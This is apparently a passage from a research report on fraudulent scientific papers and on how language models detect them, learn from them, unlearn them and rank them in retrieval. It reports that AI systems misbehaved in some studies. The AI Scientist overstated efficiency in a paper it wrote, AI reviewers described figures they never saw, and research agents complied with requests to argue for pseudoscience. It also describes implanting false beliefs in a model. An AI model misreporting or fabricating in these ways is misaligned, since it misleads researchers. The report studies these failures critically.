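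Earlier work suggested that fraudulent scientists write obscurely to make their claims harder to check. Markowitz measured obscurity with an index based on jargon, abstract wording, causal terms, positive words and readability. Fraudulent papers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than genuine ones. The difference was highly statistically significant, but in a random pair of one fraudulent and one genuine paper, the fraudulent one would score higher only about 58% of the time.

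The detailed results do not fit a simple theory of deliberate concealment, which predicted that fraudulent papers would be harder to read. They were easier to read on a standard measure. They also used fewer adjectives, which accounted for 86% of the difference in the index. Markowitz argues that people describing experiments that did not happen have fewer details to report.

The index alone sorted 60.7% of papers correctly, and a model using more than 100 vocabulary features reached 71.6%. That model caught 75.1% of the fraudulent papers and correctly cleared 68.0% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. In a collection of 1,000 papers, 100 of them fraudulent, it would flag 75 fraudulent papers and 288 genuine ones. Markowitz says such accuracy is too low to detect fraud in new papers.

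Scancar and colleagues' text classifier did much better in its own tests, but most of its genuine examples came from elite journals or a few countries. The weaker result with controls from the same journals may better reflect the task's difficulty, although the two studies also differ in method and the kinds of fraud they cover.

The result may partly reflect nationality, as with Scancar and colleagues' classifier, because the matching did not include the authors' country or first language. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found a similar problem in a model for predicting replication. The model's scores also tracked language style, which does not cause a finding to replicate.

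Data sharing may be a more useful signal. In the matched pairs, the odds that a fraudulent paper shared its data were about 37% of the odds for a genuine one. In SCORE, reanalysts exactly reproduced the results of 77% of papers that shared both data and code, compared with 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Shared data also let others test the paper itself. But if programs rewarded any paper with a dataset attached, mills could attach invented data or use the public datasets that some of them already analyse.

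### Pub-Guard-LLM

*Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) combined reputation and text in one system. The team retrained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 biomedical articles, about a quarter of them retracted. The model reads the title, abstract and publication details, predicts whether a publisher will retract the article and writes an explanation. Each article also comes with ratings of the authors' citation records, their institutions' average citations and the journal's rank.

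The ratings raised the model's average F1 score across five test sets from 66.5 to 76.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of retracted papers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Between 22% and 39% of the articles in each test set had been retracted, so a program that flagged every article would average about 47. Retractions are far rarer among ordinary papers, so a much larger share of the warnings there would be false.

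Some of the improvement may also come from hindsight. An index may remove a journal because of mass retractions, and ratings collected afterwards would then partly reflect those retractions. A missing rating counts as a bad sign in the model, and 41.5% of journal ratings were missing. Relying on prestige would also have missed some bad papers, because about a third of the retracted articles in the general test set had a leading author, a highly cited institution or a top-ranked journal.

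Chen and colleagues then looked for bias by comparing the model's predictions for articles with similar titles and abstracts but different ratings. Among 2,192 articles, they detected bias against low-ranked journals in 1,011 cases (46.1%), against less-cited institutions in 282 and against less-cited authors in 166. They tried several remedies, including these three:

| Version of the model | F1 score | Cases against low-ranked journals | Cases against less-cited institutions | Cases against less-cited authors |
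|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1,011 | 282 | 166 |
| Two models debate and a third decides | 73.5 | 481 | 348 | 198 |
| Extra training with some ratings reversed | 69.0 | 542 | 270 | 231 |
| Related papers added to the prompt | 49.9 | 114 | 41 | 28 |

The debate version kept most of the accuracy and halved the cases of bias involving journals, but it increased those involving institutions and authors. Adding related papers removed most of the bias, but the model then scored 49.9, barely better than a program that flags everything. A detected case of bias is only a difference in predictions. If low-ranked journals publish more bad papers, some of that difference is accurate, though it is still unfair to an honest author who publishes in one.

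### The fairness objection

Three doctors reviewed some of the model's explanations, and Chen and colleagues published three of their comments. Two were objections to the use of reputation. In one, the doctor wrote that it was unfair to discredit an author for a low citation record because "Everyone has to start somewhere." The doctor added that a poorly written abstract is not evidence of fraud, and that confusing the two could lead to legal action. In the other, the doctor wanted the model to examine the quality of the science and any record of past fraud instead. In the third comment, however, the doctor defended a paper partly because its authors came from a reputable Japanese university.

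Judging papers by their authors' country can affect many honest researchers. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, authors in China contributed to 16.5% of the ten publishers' papers and 64.8% of their retractions, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which is higher than for writing style. But the publishers had retracted only about 0.4% of the papers with Chinese authors. Even if ten times as many deserved retraction, a program that rejected all of these papers would discard about 23 sound ones for every bad one. The proportion of bad papers is much higher in some areas of cancer research, but a researcher's country still does not show whether that person ran the experiment.

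The ratio also varies widely, from 1.9 at Elsevier to 6.8 at SAGE, excluding IOS Press, a small publisher with a ratio of 940. Much of this variation may depend on which groups of papers each publisher has investigated. If editors examine papers from one country more closely, they will find more problems there, and a model trained on the resulting retractions will learn to flag papers from that country for editors to check.

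Defenders of these signals can reply that a warning can justify a closer look without settling whether a paper is sound. An editor can ask for raw data, for example, without rejecting the paper. Chen and colleagues say that their own system's output should only support human review, and that nobody should use it to rank researchers, accuse them of misconduct or reject manuscripts automatically.

This reply is convincing when the check is quick and relies on evidence in the paper, such as gene sequences, images or data. It is weaker when the check delays publication for months, because researchers at poorer institutions would bear most of the delay. Editors could reduce the unfairness by also checking a random sample of all papers, which would show whether the signal finds more problems than chance. A chatbot that leaves out a paper because of its authors' country or institution does not check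 the paper itself, and the authors would never know that there was a suspicion to answer.

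## Experiments in making models weigh their sources

A signal about a paper's reliability is useful only if it changes what a model learns or writes. Developers can drop a suspect paper before training, label it during training, try to remove its claims afterwards, or rank and label it when the model searches for an answer. Researchers have tested versions of all four approaches, but mostly with web addresses, artificial tags and invented documents rather than fraudulent papers.

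### Dropping papers before training

None of the experiments described here measures how a model's answers change when a developer removes retracted papers from its training data. The nearest evidence is about junk text in general. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models to memorise made-up biographical facts. When seven-eighths of the training data was junk resembling random facts, the models stored much less useful knowledge per parameter unless they trained for much longer.

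That is a good reason to remove junk but a weak reason to remove retracted papers, which make up only 0.031% of the documents in peS2o. The junk in the experiment took up room but did not contradict the useful facts. The case for removing retracted papers therefore depends on whether they cause false answers, which the experiment did not measure.

Dropping so few papers would at least take little from the corpus, but dropping papers on suspicion would take much more. If a developer removed all 261,245 cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged, and between 8% and 41% of those flags were false, the corpus would lose between 21,000 and 107,000 sound papers. Labelling suspect papers instead would keep the sound ones available to the model.

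### Labelling each document's source

Ordinary pretraining usually gives a model a document's text but not its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model could use the address to predict the text but was not trained to predict the address itself. For the last 10%, they trained on documents without addresses so that the finished model would also work when users did not supply one.

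The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text with addresses included. It averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without addresses. Training without addresses took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so including them reduced the data needed by a third. However, scores rose on seven tests and fell on three, and the researchers trained each model only once.

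The score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5. This is only slight evidence that source labels make a model more truthful, because ordinary training with more or better-selected data raised the score to 37.8.

The final stage without addresses was essential. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3 when the researchers tested it without them.

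Gao and colleagues found that replacing each address with a random code worked just as well. The model needed only a sign that certain documents came from the same place, not a recognisable name such as "Wikipedia". They suggest that the model may learn by itself which groups of documents are useful, or may just organise what it learns better, without distinguishing the documents by quality.

If the first explanation is right, a developer could label papers with arbitrary journal codes without deciding which journals are good. Website addresses would be too coarse, because every paper collected from PubMed Central would have the same one, whether it appeared in *The Lancet* or in a journal that a paper mill had captured.

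A user or developer can also add a website's address to the question. On a test of common sense, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The two sites differ in style and subject as well as accuracy, so the model may have been imitating a quiz rather than judging which site was more reliable.

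Allen-Zhu and Li found that a label could also reduce the harm from junk. They put a special symbol in front of the useful documents and left the junk unmarked. With the symbol, a model trained on each useful fact 300 times alongside the junk stored about as much as a model trained on each fact 100 times without junk, so labelling was a partial substitute for removing the junk.

### When source labels hurt

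Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that source labels can also make a model worse. They generated sequences of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, which had five levels of rules and two possible sets of rules at each level. Half the training sequences had up to five labels identifying the rules that had produced them, and the other half had no labels.

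The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and measured how often they completed it grammatically:

| Length of the prompt (symbols) | No labels in training | Three labels | All five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The models trained with three or more labels failed on the shortest prompts in the table because they could not tell which grammar a sequence came from. The researchers explain this by splitting the model's task into two parts:

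probability of an answer = sum over all sources of (probability of the source, given the prompt × probability of the answer, given the prompt and the source)

Labels make it easier for a model to learn what each source would say. But a model that often receives them gets less practice at working out the source from the text.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for science. Suppose 10% of papers in sound journals support a claim, compared with 90% in questionable journals. If a model assigns a 90% probability that a question calls for the sound journals' answer, it supports the claim with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If it cannot tell which answer the question calls for and weights both kinds of journal equally, the probability rises to 50%.

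These results are compatible with the gains in Gao and colleagues' study, whose main tests used fairly long prompts, with five worked examples before each question. Many people ask chatbots short questions, but real questions contain far more clues than five meaningless symbols, and Higuchi and colleagues did not finish with a stage of unlabelled training. A developer could also add a suitable label to every question automatically.

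### Learning which tags to trust

A model would benefit more from source labels if it learned to believe some sources more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether this happens without a special training method. They replaced most of the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents were questions and answers, such as one stating that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions saying whom a string stood for.

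Each definition had one of two meaningless tags, here called A and B. Definitions with tag A always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with tag B always named the wrong person. The researchers then trained the model on correct definitions of new strings, without any questions to show which tag was reliable. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about people whose definitions had tag A. Because the tags were random, the model could only have learned the difference from the earlier training.

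The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. In one unexplained exception, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with tag A when the researchers asked it directly whom a string stood for. This exception disappeared when they combined both stages of training.

In another version, 95% of the definitions with tag A were true and 95% of those with tag B were false. The model absorbed the false definitions with tag A more than the true definitions with tag B, even though other training documents contradicted the false ones. If journal labels worked the same way, a model would be more likely to believe a fabricated paper in a good journal and to ignore a sound paper in a bad one.

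The model also learned which sources were reliable from agreement within its training data, but sources can agree and still be wrong. Hundreds of mill papers built from one template agree with each other and may cite each other, which could make their journals look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern that the popularity of conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model about which sources to trust.

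### Retraction status as a training label

None of these experiments used journal names or retraction status as the label, and there seems to be no published test of training a general model with either. Chen and colleagues trained Pub-Guard-LLM with ratings of journals, authors and institutions, but to predict retractions rather than to answer scientific questions. Publication details raised the F1 score of every model they tested by 1.3 to 9.7 points, so models can use such information when they are given it.

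Unlike dropping retracted papers, labeling papers by journal might reduce the influence of fabricated papers that nobody has caught. If a model learned that papers from a particular journal often disagree with other research, it might give less weight to that journal's papers, including the undetected fabrications. A label showing only retraction status could not directly identify those fabrications, because they would have the same label as sound papers.

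Instead of attaching a code, a developer could keep a retracted paper and state in the text that its findings are false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model might still absorb those findings. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in related tasks. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false only slightly weakened its belief, except with some absurd claims, such as a different law of gravity. An appendix reports that documents openly marked as false also shifted the model's beliefs, though less.

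*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes pairing each marked falsehood with the correct information and making these pairs 5–10% of the text in a later training stage. The pairing is sensible because it gives the model something true to say. But it suits vaccine myths better than fabricated papers, because the correct information about a little-studied molecule may not be known.

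### Removing claims after training

When a publisher retracts a paper after a model has been trained on it, the developer can try to make the model forget it. In an August 2026 evaluation of this approach, Paul and colleagues tested 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine, and 141 from 91 retracted papers. They trained each model to unlearn one of two differently worded sets of questions and then tested it on both.

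One method, called gradient difference, changes the model's parameters θ as follows:

new θ = θ − η × (w₁ × gradient of the error on questions to keep − w₂ × gradient of the error on questions to forget)

A gradient gives the direction in which an error rises fastest, η is the size of the step, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two aims. Each step makes the expected answers to the unwanted questions less likely while protecting the answers to the other questions.

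As with the retracted papers, the method mostly suppressed particular wordings of the computer science claims. Olmo 3's score fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the reworded ones. A user who phrased a question differently would probably still get the old claim.

The harsher method, negative preference optimisation, lowered Llama 3's scores on both wordings of the questions but also damaged its general knowledge. In one run on the retracted papers, the model's score fell from 76% to 2% on the questions used for unlearning and from 85% to 44% on the reworded ones. When the method produced a similar reduction with the medical claims, it also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 65% to 43%.

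A model that had only forgotten the claims should have scored higher than 2% by guessing, because many of the questions offered only two or four options. Llama 3 had probably learned to avoid the expected answers or had stopped giving usable ones.

The damage could also reach sound research on related subjects. When the researchers used the same method on Olmo 3, its score on earlier papers cited by the retracted ones fell from 87% to 69%. Its score on the retracted claims fell only somewhat more, from 88% to 63%.

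Paul and colleagues found that removal worked better when they used more rewordings of each question and when a claim was less deeply rooted in the training data. Claims from mill papers that few people cite may therefore be easier to remove than these results suggest. The study used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how well removal would work in the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

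Developers could instead train a model on corrections, as Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on false claims. But at 40,000 documents per claim, correcting one claim from each retracted paper in peS2o would take about 490 million documents, more than 12 times the size of the collection. Developers would also need a correct finding to replace each false one.

### Ranking documents by source

Changes to retrieval are much cheaper because they leave the model alone. Many retrieval systems rank documents by similarity, a number that measures how closely a document's content matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this number by a prior, meaning a fixed estimate of how reliable each type of source is:

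score = similarity × source prior

They chose the priors by judgement, giving 0.95 to peer-reviewed research, 0.90 to government documents, 0.75 to established news, 0.50 to blogs and 0.40 to users' posts. The similarities in this example are invented:

| Document | Similarity | Source prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound peer-reviewed paper | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Blog post | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
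| Paper-mill article in an indexed journal | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PubPeer comment exposing the paper-mill article | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The formula correctly ranks the sound paper above the blog post. But it gives the paper-mill article the same prior as the sound paper, and the paper-mill article comes first because it matches the question more closely. The comment that exposes the fraud comes last. A blog post can never outrank a peer-reviewed paper whose similarity is above 0.53, even if the post explains that the paper is fake.

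Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten medical questions and 120 documents, including ten they had written to contain misleading claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But the average number of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, so most of the improvement came from replacing other irrelevant documents. On two questions, the number of misleading documents rose from one to two.

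This was also a fairly easy test, because all ten misleading documents had labels with low priors, such as "AI-generated". When the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of better sources, the system was less able to suppress them. Paper-mill articles get that kind of label when they are published in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Ranking papers by citations and journal

A finer score could distinguish between peer-reviewed papers. Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyGen*, built a system that chooses papers for an AI-written review article. It first finds papers similar to the topic, then adds any paper that at least two of them cite. It ranks the whole collection by relevance, variety and "academic impact", which is a weighted sum:

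impact = α × citation score + β × author score + γ × journal score

The author score uses measures such as an author's total citations, and the journal score uses similar figures for the journal or conference. Developers can set the weights α, β and γ.

The researchers tested the system on the topics of 120 highly cited reviews written by people. About 16% of the papers it selected were in the reviews' reference lists, compared with 5% for a search by similarity alone. It found 18% of the papers the reviews cited, compared with 7% for the similarity search. The system differed from that search in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from citation and journal data.

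A match with a human reference list is also a poor measure of soundness. Authors tend to cite famous papers from respected journals, so a system that favors such papers will match more of the list, whether or not the papers' results are true. The step that adds cited papers is another weakness, because if the search finds two mill papers that cite a third, that step adds the third to the collection.

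### Labels in the prompt

Instead of hiding suspect documents, a retrieval system can show them to the model with a label. Gracia tested this with 59 passages of European Union law that officials had later corrected. Five chatbot models saw the original and corrected versions side by side and had to choose the one that applied. The researcher presented each pair in both orders, with different amounts of information:

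| Information given with the two versions | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the law and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| Name, location, date and a label identifying the original and the correction | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models were close to guessing. The four larger models chose whichever version came second in 82% to 95% of cases. With labels, those four chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time, while Mistral 7B, the smallest model, did so 65% of the time.

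The result shows that larger models can use a clear label in the prompt. The test was easy, though, because the label almost gave the answer away. Gracia did not test labels in training data, which would be harder for a model to use because it would have to connect them with a question that someone asks months later in different words.

Scientific retractions also differ from EU legal corrections, which give the right wording, so the model only has to choose it. A retraction notice usually offers no replacement result, so the model has to leave the finding out or explain that it is unreliable. Thelwall and colleagues accidentally submitted two retraction notices, and both received very low quality scores, but two are too few to show how models would handle retracted papers in an ordinary answer.

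### Ignoring poor sources

In many searches, a model has to judge sources from clues such as the web address and writing style. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined this ability with AI-written documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated a source such as an encyclopedia, a newspaper, 4chan or a fan fiction site, and carried a matching web address. Because the subjects did not exist, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

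The researchers warned the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. These error rates are for 4chan posts, fan fiction and conspiratorial documents with no named source:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only a poor source has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Answer correctly when a good and a poor source disagree | 10–28% | 3–16% | 1–28% |
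| Write a summary without using facts from the poor source | 20–46% | 5–25% | 41–56% |

OpenAI's o3 usually chose the better source when two disagreed. But when the only answer came from fan fiction, it repeated that answer almost every time, despite instructions to say it did not know. The models could identify the less trustworthy source when asked, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes noted that a document was fan fiction and later included a detail from it in the summary.

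In the first two tasks, the models handled conflicts between sources fairly well but failed most often when a poor source was the only one with an answer. This matters for fraudulent science because a fabricated paper may be the only source with an answer about an obscure molecule.

Mill papers should also be harder to recognise than the poor sources in this test, because they imitate ordinary research and may have a respectable publisher's address. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used real news articles, whose styles were more alike, GPT-4o's error rate on conflicting sources rose from an average of about 20% to 29%.

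The newest models in the test date from 2025, and models that reasoned before answering generally did better, so current models may make fewer mistakes. But the test does not measure how often models discount poor sources without a warning. Error rates would probably have been higher without one.

### Looking up retractions

A research tool can avoid some of these judgements by checking each paper against a retraction register, which is more reliable than asking the model.

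The best evidence that a lookup helps comes from MIT Technology Review's tests of Consensus, which cited far fewer retracted papers after its developer added better retraction data. The tests used only 21 papers, and other changes to the product may have contributed. Still, the improvement on real retracted papers is larger than any training method has achieved, and the developer did not have to retrain a model.

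## Risks for AI-assisted research in theory and observation

An AI research system that relies on a fabricated paper can spread the error further than a chatbot that gives one person a wrong answer. The system may use the paper to choose its next experiment, then publish the result where other systems will find it. Researchers have observed problems at several of these steps, but none of the studies described here followed a fabricated paper through all of them.

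### From literature search to publication

Research agents are AI systems that carry out much of a study themselves, using tools such as search engines and code. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. One part plans the work, often after searching the literature for ideas. A second writes and runs code, a third writes the paper from the results and sources, and a reviewer agent criticises the draft. Early errors carry forward because each part works from what the earlier ones produced.

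| Step | What an unreliable paper can do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Appear among the sources without a warning | Observed in tests with retracted papers |
| Evidence synthesis | Distort a combined result or support a sweeping summary | Distorted results observed in reviews by people; sweeping AI summaries observed with ordinary papers |
| Choice of hypothesis | Lead an agent to study an effect that does not exist | Agents developed false claims that researchers gave them; no test with paper-mill articles |
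| Automated review | Pass as sound support for a new paper | AI reviewers missed errors in tests, but not specifically fabricated sources |
| Publication | Mislead later authors and models through the new paper | Poor AI-assisted papers observed; their effect on later models only predicted |

The reviewer agent gives limited protection because it often sees only the evidence that the writer collected. It may notice that a conclusion does not match a cited abstract, but not that someone invented the experiment. It can also miss simpler problems. Rasheed and colleagues describe an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers. The aim was to train a model with fewer computing resources without losing accuracy. The method improved accuracy but used more resources, and the paper still claimed improved efficiency.

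### Chauhan's amplification argument

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that research agents could worsen a bias that science already has. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so the literature makes hypotheses look more successful than they are. Chauhan calls the difference the null result gap:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

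Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies confirmed about 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan's rough estimates of the gap for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points. Much of this gap comes from honest research, such as small studies with lucky results. Fabricated papers probably widen it, since paper mills have little reason to fabricate negative results.

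Three stages of an agent's work could then favor positive results further. A search phrased around a hypothesis tends to match papers that support it. The model may leave out caveats when it writes, and an AI evaluator may prefer confident, novel claims. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier:

amplification = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

With more cautious multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the result is 1.52.

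### Problems with the calculation

Chauhan based these multipliers loosely on other studies, some of which measured something different, and did not measure them in a research agent. The retrieval figure rests partly on a finding that strong results in social science were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. The gap already includes that bias, so using it again for retrieval risks counting it twice. The evaluation figure draws on AI judges' preference for whichever of two answers comes first, which could help a negative result as easily as a positive one.

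Multiplying the figures also assumes that the stages are independent. Chauhan acknowledges that they probably are not, and suggests that the true amplification may be higher because a one-sided search encourages one-sided writing. But it could also be lower, because if the search returns only positive papers, the writing stage has no negative results left to omit.

Chauhan calculates the index in two ways under the same name. The definition gives 2.18, but a later example multiplies that by the gap in psychology (0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22). Chauhan explains that the index is not a probability, but the gap is a difference between two shares, so its size is limited. Even if an agent presented every psychology hypothesis as successful, 36% would still hold up, so the gap could not exceed 0.64, or 1.14 times its original size.

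The multiplier makes more sense if it applies to the odds that a result is presented as positive. A share of 92% means odds of 11.5 to 1, and multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%:

| Positive share in the literature | After amplification of 1.52 | After amplification of 2.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 92% | 95% | 96% |

On this interpretation, amplification matters most where the literature is still divided. In Chauhan's psychology example, nearly all the distortion exists before an agent reads anything.

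Agents do not always favor positive results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two projects in detail and found, to the researchers' surprise, that the agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. Two projects are too few to establish a general tendency, but they show that the bias Chauhan assumes is not inevitable.

The argument is therefore a reasonable warning about the direction of a possible bias, but 2.18 is not an estimate of its size. Researchers could measure it by giving agents collections of papers with a known share of negative results and comparing that share with what the agents report. Chauhan proposes such tests, along with databases of failed experiments that agents could search. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) also supports such databases, arguing that AI has made large numbers of failed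 experiments easy to search and use.

### A score for handling retractions

Chauhan also proposes scoring research agents on how they handle retracted papers:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

If an agent supports its claims with 25 citations and one is to a retracted paper without a warning, the agent scores 0.96. Mentioning a retracted paper to explain what went wrong doesn't lower the score. If there are no supporting citations, the formula divides by 1 instead of 0.

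Chauhan expects a system that never checks for retractions to score about 0.998 on ordinary questions, because few papers have been retracted. A perfect system would score 1, so the two would be almost impossible to tell apart. On questions about the least-studied RNA molecules, where publishers have retracted about a fifth of the papers, a system that cited papers at random would score about 0.8. The score is therefore useful only on questions where retracted papers are common.

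An agent could also improve its score without handling retractions any better. An agent with two unmarked retracted papers among ten citations scores 0.8, but adding 30 sound citations raises its score to 0.95. An agent that cites nothing scores 1. The score does not reflect how much a conclusion depends on each paper, and citing a fabricated paper does not lower the score if no publisher has retracted it. A better test would also measure whether the agent's conclusion changes when the retracted papers are removed.

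### Summaries that claim too much

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides more direct evidence about how AI systems summarise research. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether each summary broadened a conclusion by dropping a quantity and describing a whole group, stating a past result as a present-tense fact, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

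Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did. Asking it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Across the study's prompts and sets of abstracts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 added broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. Claude models did so in at most 20% of cases, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

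Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. The difference in percentages is smaller, because odds rise faster than percentages do. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, this odds ratio would imply that 68% of the AI summaries had one, or 2.3 times as many.

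A broader conclusion can be true, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified it. They ran their latest tests in March 2025, so current models may behave differently. Still, broadening conclusions in this way could make a fabricated paper more harmful. A paper-mill article might report that silencing a gene slowed growth in one line of cancer cells. If a summary turns this into "the gene drives bone cancer", an agent looking for drug targets gets a stronger false lead than the article offered.

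### Research agents given a false premise

*PseudoBench* (2026) tested whether research agents would resist a false claim. The researchers chose 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and gave seven agents each claim with supposed evidence for it. The agents had to plan a study, carry it out and write a paper supporting the claim. An AI judge then scored each paper from 0 to 100 on its quality, how closely it kept to the claim and how persuasive it was:

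resistance = 100 − average of the three scores

The most resistant agent scored 27.4 and the least resistant 15.4. Agents openly refused in at most 4% of cases. The average time to write a paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes. On a sample of 100 papers, the judge's scores agreed closely with a person's.

The resistance score is harsh because it penalizes good writing. A perfectly written paper that completely rejected the claim would score only 67. The prompt also asked agents to support the claim, so the low scores partly measure obedience. With a neutral prompt, one agent, Codex, rejected the claim in 48.5% of its papers instead of 7%, and its average persuasiveness fell from 74.2 to 19.7. The researchers count the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, which is probably too high. A paper counted as a rejection only if it received the lowest of five marks for preserving the claim,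 so one that seriously weakened the claim could still count as support.

Even so, agents in the neutral test sometimes developed claims that contradict basic science. Across the main tests, agents followed claims about physics, engineering and earth science more closely than claims about mathematics or mysticism. The researchers suggest that claims resembling ordinary science are harder to resist unless the agent can check them by calculation. Paper-mill articles resemble ordinary science far more than claims about a perpetual motion machine do, so agents may question them even less, though *PseudoBench* did not test this.

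### Reviewers that miss errors

Journals and conferences could catch such papers, but AI tools are also entering peer review. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. Supplying the figures slightly raised the scores they gave and made them worse at finding errors.

The bias towards praise varies by model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of machine learning papers for phrases such as "highly recommend". These appeared in 94% of reviews by Llama, 42% by Qwen and 32% by a GPT model (50 reviews each), compared with 23% of 192 reviews by people. A reviewer inclined to praise is a weak check on dubious papers, though a warmer tone does not prove that it misses more fraud.

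AI reviewers may also favor AI-written work. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones on the same topics, while human reviewers showed no such preference. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites evidence that AI reviewers penalize authors who disclose limitations. This would give fabricators an advantage, because they can invent a study with no limitations to disclose.

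### Cheaper papers from public data

The clearest change in the literature is a surge of formulaic papers based on public health datasets. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) studied papers that used NHANES, a large US health survey, to link one factor with one disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

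The data are real, but many of the findings may be due to chance. Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to a factor such as vitamin D or blood cadmium, and each treated its result as a single test. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests, only 13 results remained significant. Their correction was strict, and all 28 would remain significant under the more common Benjamini-Hochberg method. But neither method accounts for unpublished tests. A recent round of the survey has more than 700 variables, and testing every one against depression would produce about 35 significant results by chance alone.

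Authors also chose which years of the survey to use. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available data. Two of them linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999. Trying different years gives an author more chances to find a significant result, but Suchak and colleagues could not tell which authors had done this.

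In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026), Spick, Onoja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 36 datasets and found it in nine. Papers using those nine datasets numbered 23,005 in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast from earlier years. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using one US database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

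The excess of 11,577 papers includes legitimate research prompted by new material in some datasets. Spick and colleagues could not distinguish paper mills from individuals using AI, and they inferred the role of AI mainly from timing and repetitive titles. Easy automation is still a plausible cause of such a fast rise. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers responded by no longer considering studies based only on NHANES without additional research.

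### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to count because a cited paper either exists or does not. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in medical articles for a letter in *The Lancet*. According to the University of Eastern Finland's 2026 announcement of the audit, they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, and some of the fabricated references had already reached systematic reviews.

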